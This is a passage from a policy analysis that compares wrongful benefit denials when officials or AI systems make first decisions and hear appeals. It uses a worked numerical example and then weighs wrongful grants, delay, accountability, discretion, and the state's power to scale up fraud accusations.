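where *N* is the number of applications, *e* the share of them wrongly denied, *a* the share of wrongly denied people who appeal, and *r* the chance that an appeal reverses a wrong denial.

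In a hypothetical program with 100,000 applications, officials wrongly deny 8 percent of applicants and an AI system wrongly denies 4 percent. If a person hears the appeals, 10 percent of wrongly denied applicants appeal, which is close to the real rate in Medicare Advantage, and 60 percent of them win. An automated appeal is quick and free, so 50 percent use it, but only 40 percent of them win because the reviewing model makes some of the same errors as the first. In the last arrangement, 20 percent of the wrongly denied applicants who lose the automated appeal then appeal to a person, and 60 percent of them win.

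| First decision | Appeal | Wrongful denials | Reversed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 8,000 | 480 | 7,520 |
| AI | Human | 4,000 | 240 | 3,760 |
| AI | AI | 4,000 | 800 | 3,200 |
| AI | AI, then human | 4,000 | 944 | 3,056 |

If both systems offer the same human appeal, 3,760 more people remain wrongly denied when a human makes the first decision than when an AI does. Better appeals could hardly close that gap, because about 88 percent of the people the human system wrongly denied would have to appeal. Giving officials AI advice would help, but if it cut their wrongful denial rate to 6 percent, 5,640 people would still be wrongly denied after appeals.

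Putting a human on the appeal adds far fewer wrongful denials. Human appeals leave 560 more wrongful denials in place than automated ones, only because fewer people use them. If just 10 percent of the wrongly denied used the automated appeal, it would leave 3,840 wrongful denials, more than the human appeal does. If a third of them used the human appeal, both would leave the same number. When a human reviews cases after the automated appeal, the reviewer corrects another 144 wrongful denials.

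A defender of human first decisions therefore has to say what the extra 3,760 people get in return. They get a refusal from an official who considered their case and can answer for it, when the AI would have approved them. People whom the AI refuses can still appeal to a person, but no person considers their case unless they ask, and most people don't appeal. An agency could make up for that loss by automatically sending refusals to a human reviewer while leaving approvals to the AI.

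Nevada is using its AI late in the process, on unemployment appeals. The Associated Press' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026) reports a total price of $2.6 million. A state with that much to spend on AI might do better to spend it on first decisions and keep its referees' time for the people who contest them.

The example depends on the gap between 8 and 4 percent. If the AI wrongly denied 7.5 percent, having officials decide first would leave only 470 more wrongful denials, and accountability might well be worth that. In a complex program where the AI did worse than officials, accuracy alone would be enough reason to keep the officials.

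### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out people who receive money they shouldn't. A system could reach zero wrongful denials by approving everyone, so an agency has to compare wrongful grants too, including those made on appeal. Suppose that the program rightly refuses 30,000 people, that they appeal at the same rates as the wrongly refused, and that human and automated reviewers each mistakenly grant 5 percent of these appeals. Human appeals would then produce 150 wrongful grants and automated ones 750. Compared with human appeals, automated appeals would result in 560 fewer wrongful denials but 600 more wrongful grants. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to refuse someone in need than to pay someone who doesn't qualify.

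Delay is missing as well. Magesh and colleagues report that the share of unemployment payments arriving on time fell from 90 percent to 52 percent during the pandemic. A claimant can lose their home if a correct decision comes three months late. Fast AI approvals would help most at such times. But a system that properly waits for missing facts, as Afane and colleagues recommend, will be slower than one that guesses.

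The formula also leaves out the value of reasons and sanctions. It counts a refusal that someone explains and defends the same as an unexplained one, and it ignores whether anyone is penalized for a mistake. Most of this value can survive an AI first decision if a person adopts the reasons when someone complains and the agency is liable for mistakes it fails to correct. The value is lost if the human appeal is only a formality, in which case *r* is also close to zero.

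Finally, the formula covers only one year. An agency that repairs a fault in its software protects every later applicant. But if nobody repairs the fault, it will harm the same kinds of people every year, whereas someone refused by a careless official may meet a careful one next time. An AI system that makes fewer errors could therefore still be worse for a particular group. As Huq argues, returning to more error-prone officials wouldn't solve this, because their errors can fall unequally too.

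### Stakes, discretion and state power

High stakes alone don't support the common view that humans should make the highest-stakes decisions, because high stakes also make each extra error worse. If an AI system found tumors more accurately than a doctor, it would be odd to insist on the doctor because cancer is serious.

The case for involving a human earlier is stronger when an appeal would come too late to prevent serious harm, such as an eviction or a jail term. Even then, the AI could decide first. In the worked example, a person could review each of the AI's 34,000 refusals before it took effect. If reviewers still caught 60 percent of the wrong ones, 1,600 would remain, fewer than under any arrangement in the table. At $30 a review, this would cost about $1 million. Reviewers would probably catch fewer than 60 percent, since many files would contain nothing new and some reviewers would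 start approving refusals out of habit. But even if they caught 30 percent, only 2,800 wrong refusals would remain. If reviewers made the same mistakes as before, they would also wrongly approve about 1,500 people.

The need for discretion is a stronger reason to have a human decide first. When a decision depends on whether a punishment is fair or a hardship is severe, there may be no agreed error rate to put in the formula, so the accuracy objection is weaker. Huq also sees a possible benefit in leaving some of the law's goals unspecified, because officials and judges can then adapt them over time, although other institutions could do that instead. The argument for discretion is less convincing for routine questions that only sound discretionary. If officials almost always grant an exception to people who missed a deadline while in the hospital, software could grant it too.

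State power changes the balance in a different way. In the worked example, *N* is fixed because applicants decide how many claims there are. But the state chooses how many people to accuse of fraud, and automation makes each accusation cheaper. Suppose investigators accuse 10,000 people a year and are wrong about 8 percent of them, or 800 people. If an AI system is wrong only 4 percent of the time but lets the agency accuse 30,000, the agency will wrongly accuse 1,200. Something like this happened in Michigan, where the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million after it adopted MIDAS, according to Psyche.

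Huq accepts that a right to a human decision would slow the state down, and that this could be desirable, for instance with drones that can kill without a human operator. But Huq doubts that individuals invoking a right one at a time can restrain a powerful institution. A legislature could limit the number of fraud accusations directly or forbid the agency to keep the penalties. It could also require an investigator to examine the evidence and sign each accusation before the agency sends it. This would reduce accuracy only slightly if the software had already screened the cases and the investigator could drop cases but not add them. It would also prevent the agency from accusing more people than its investigators had time to consider.
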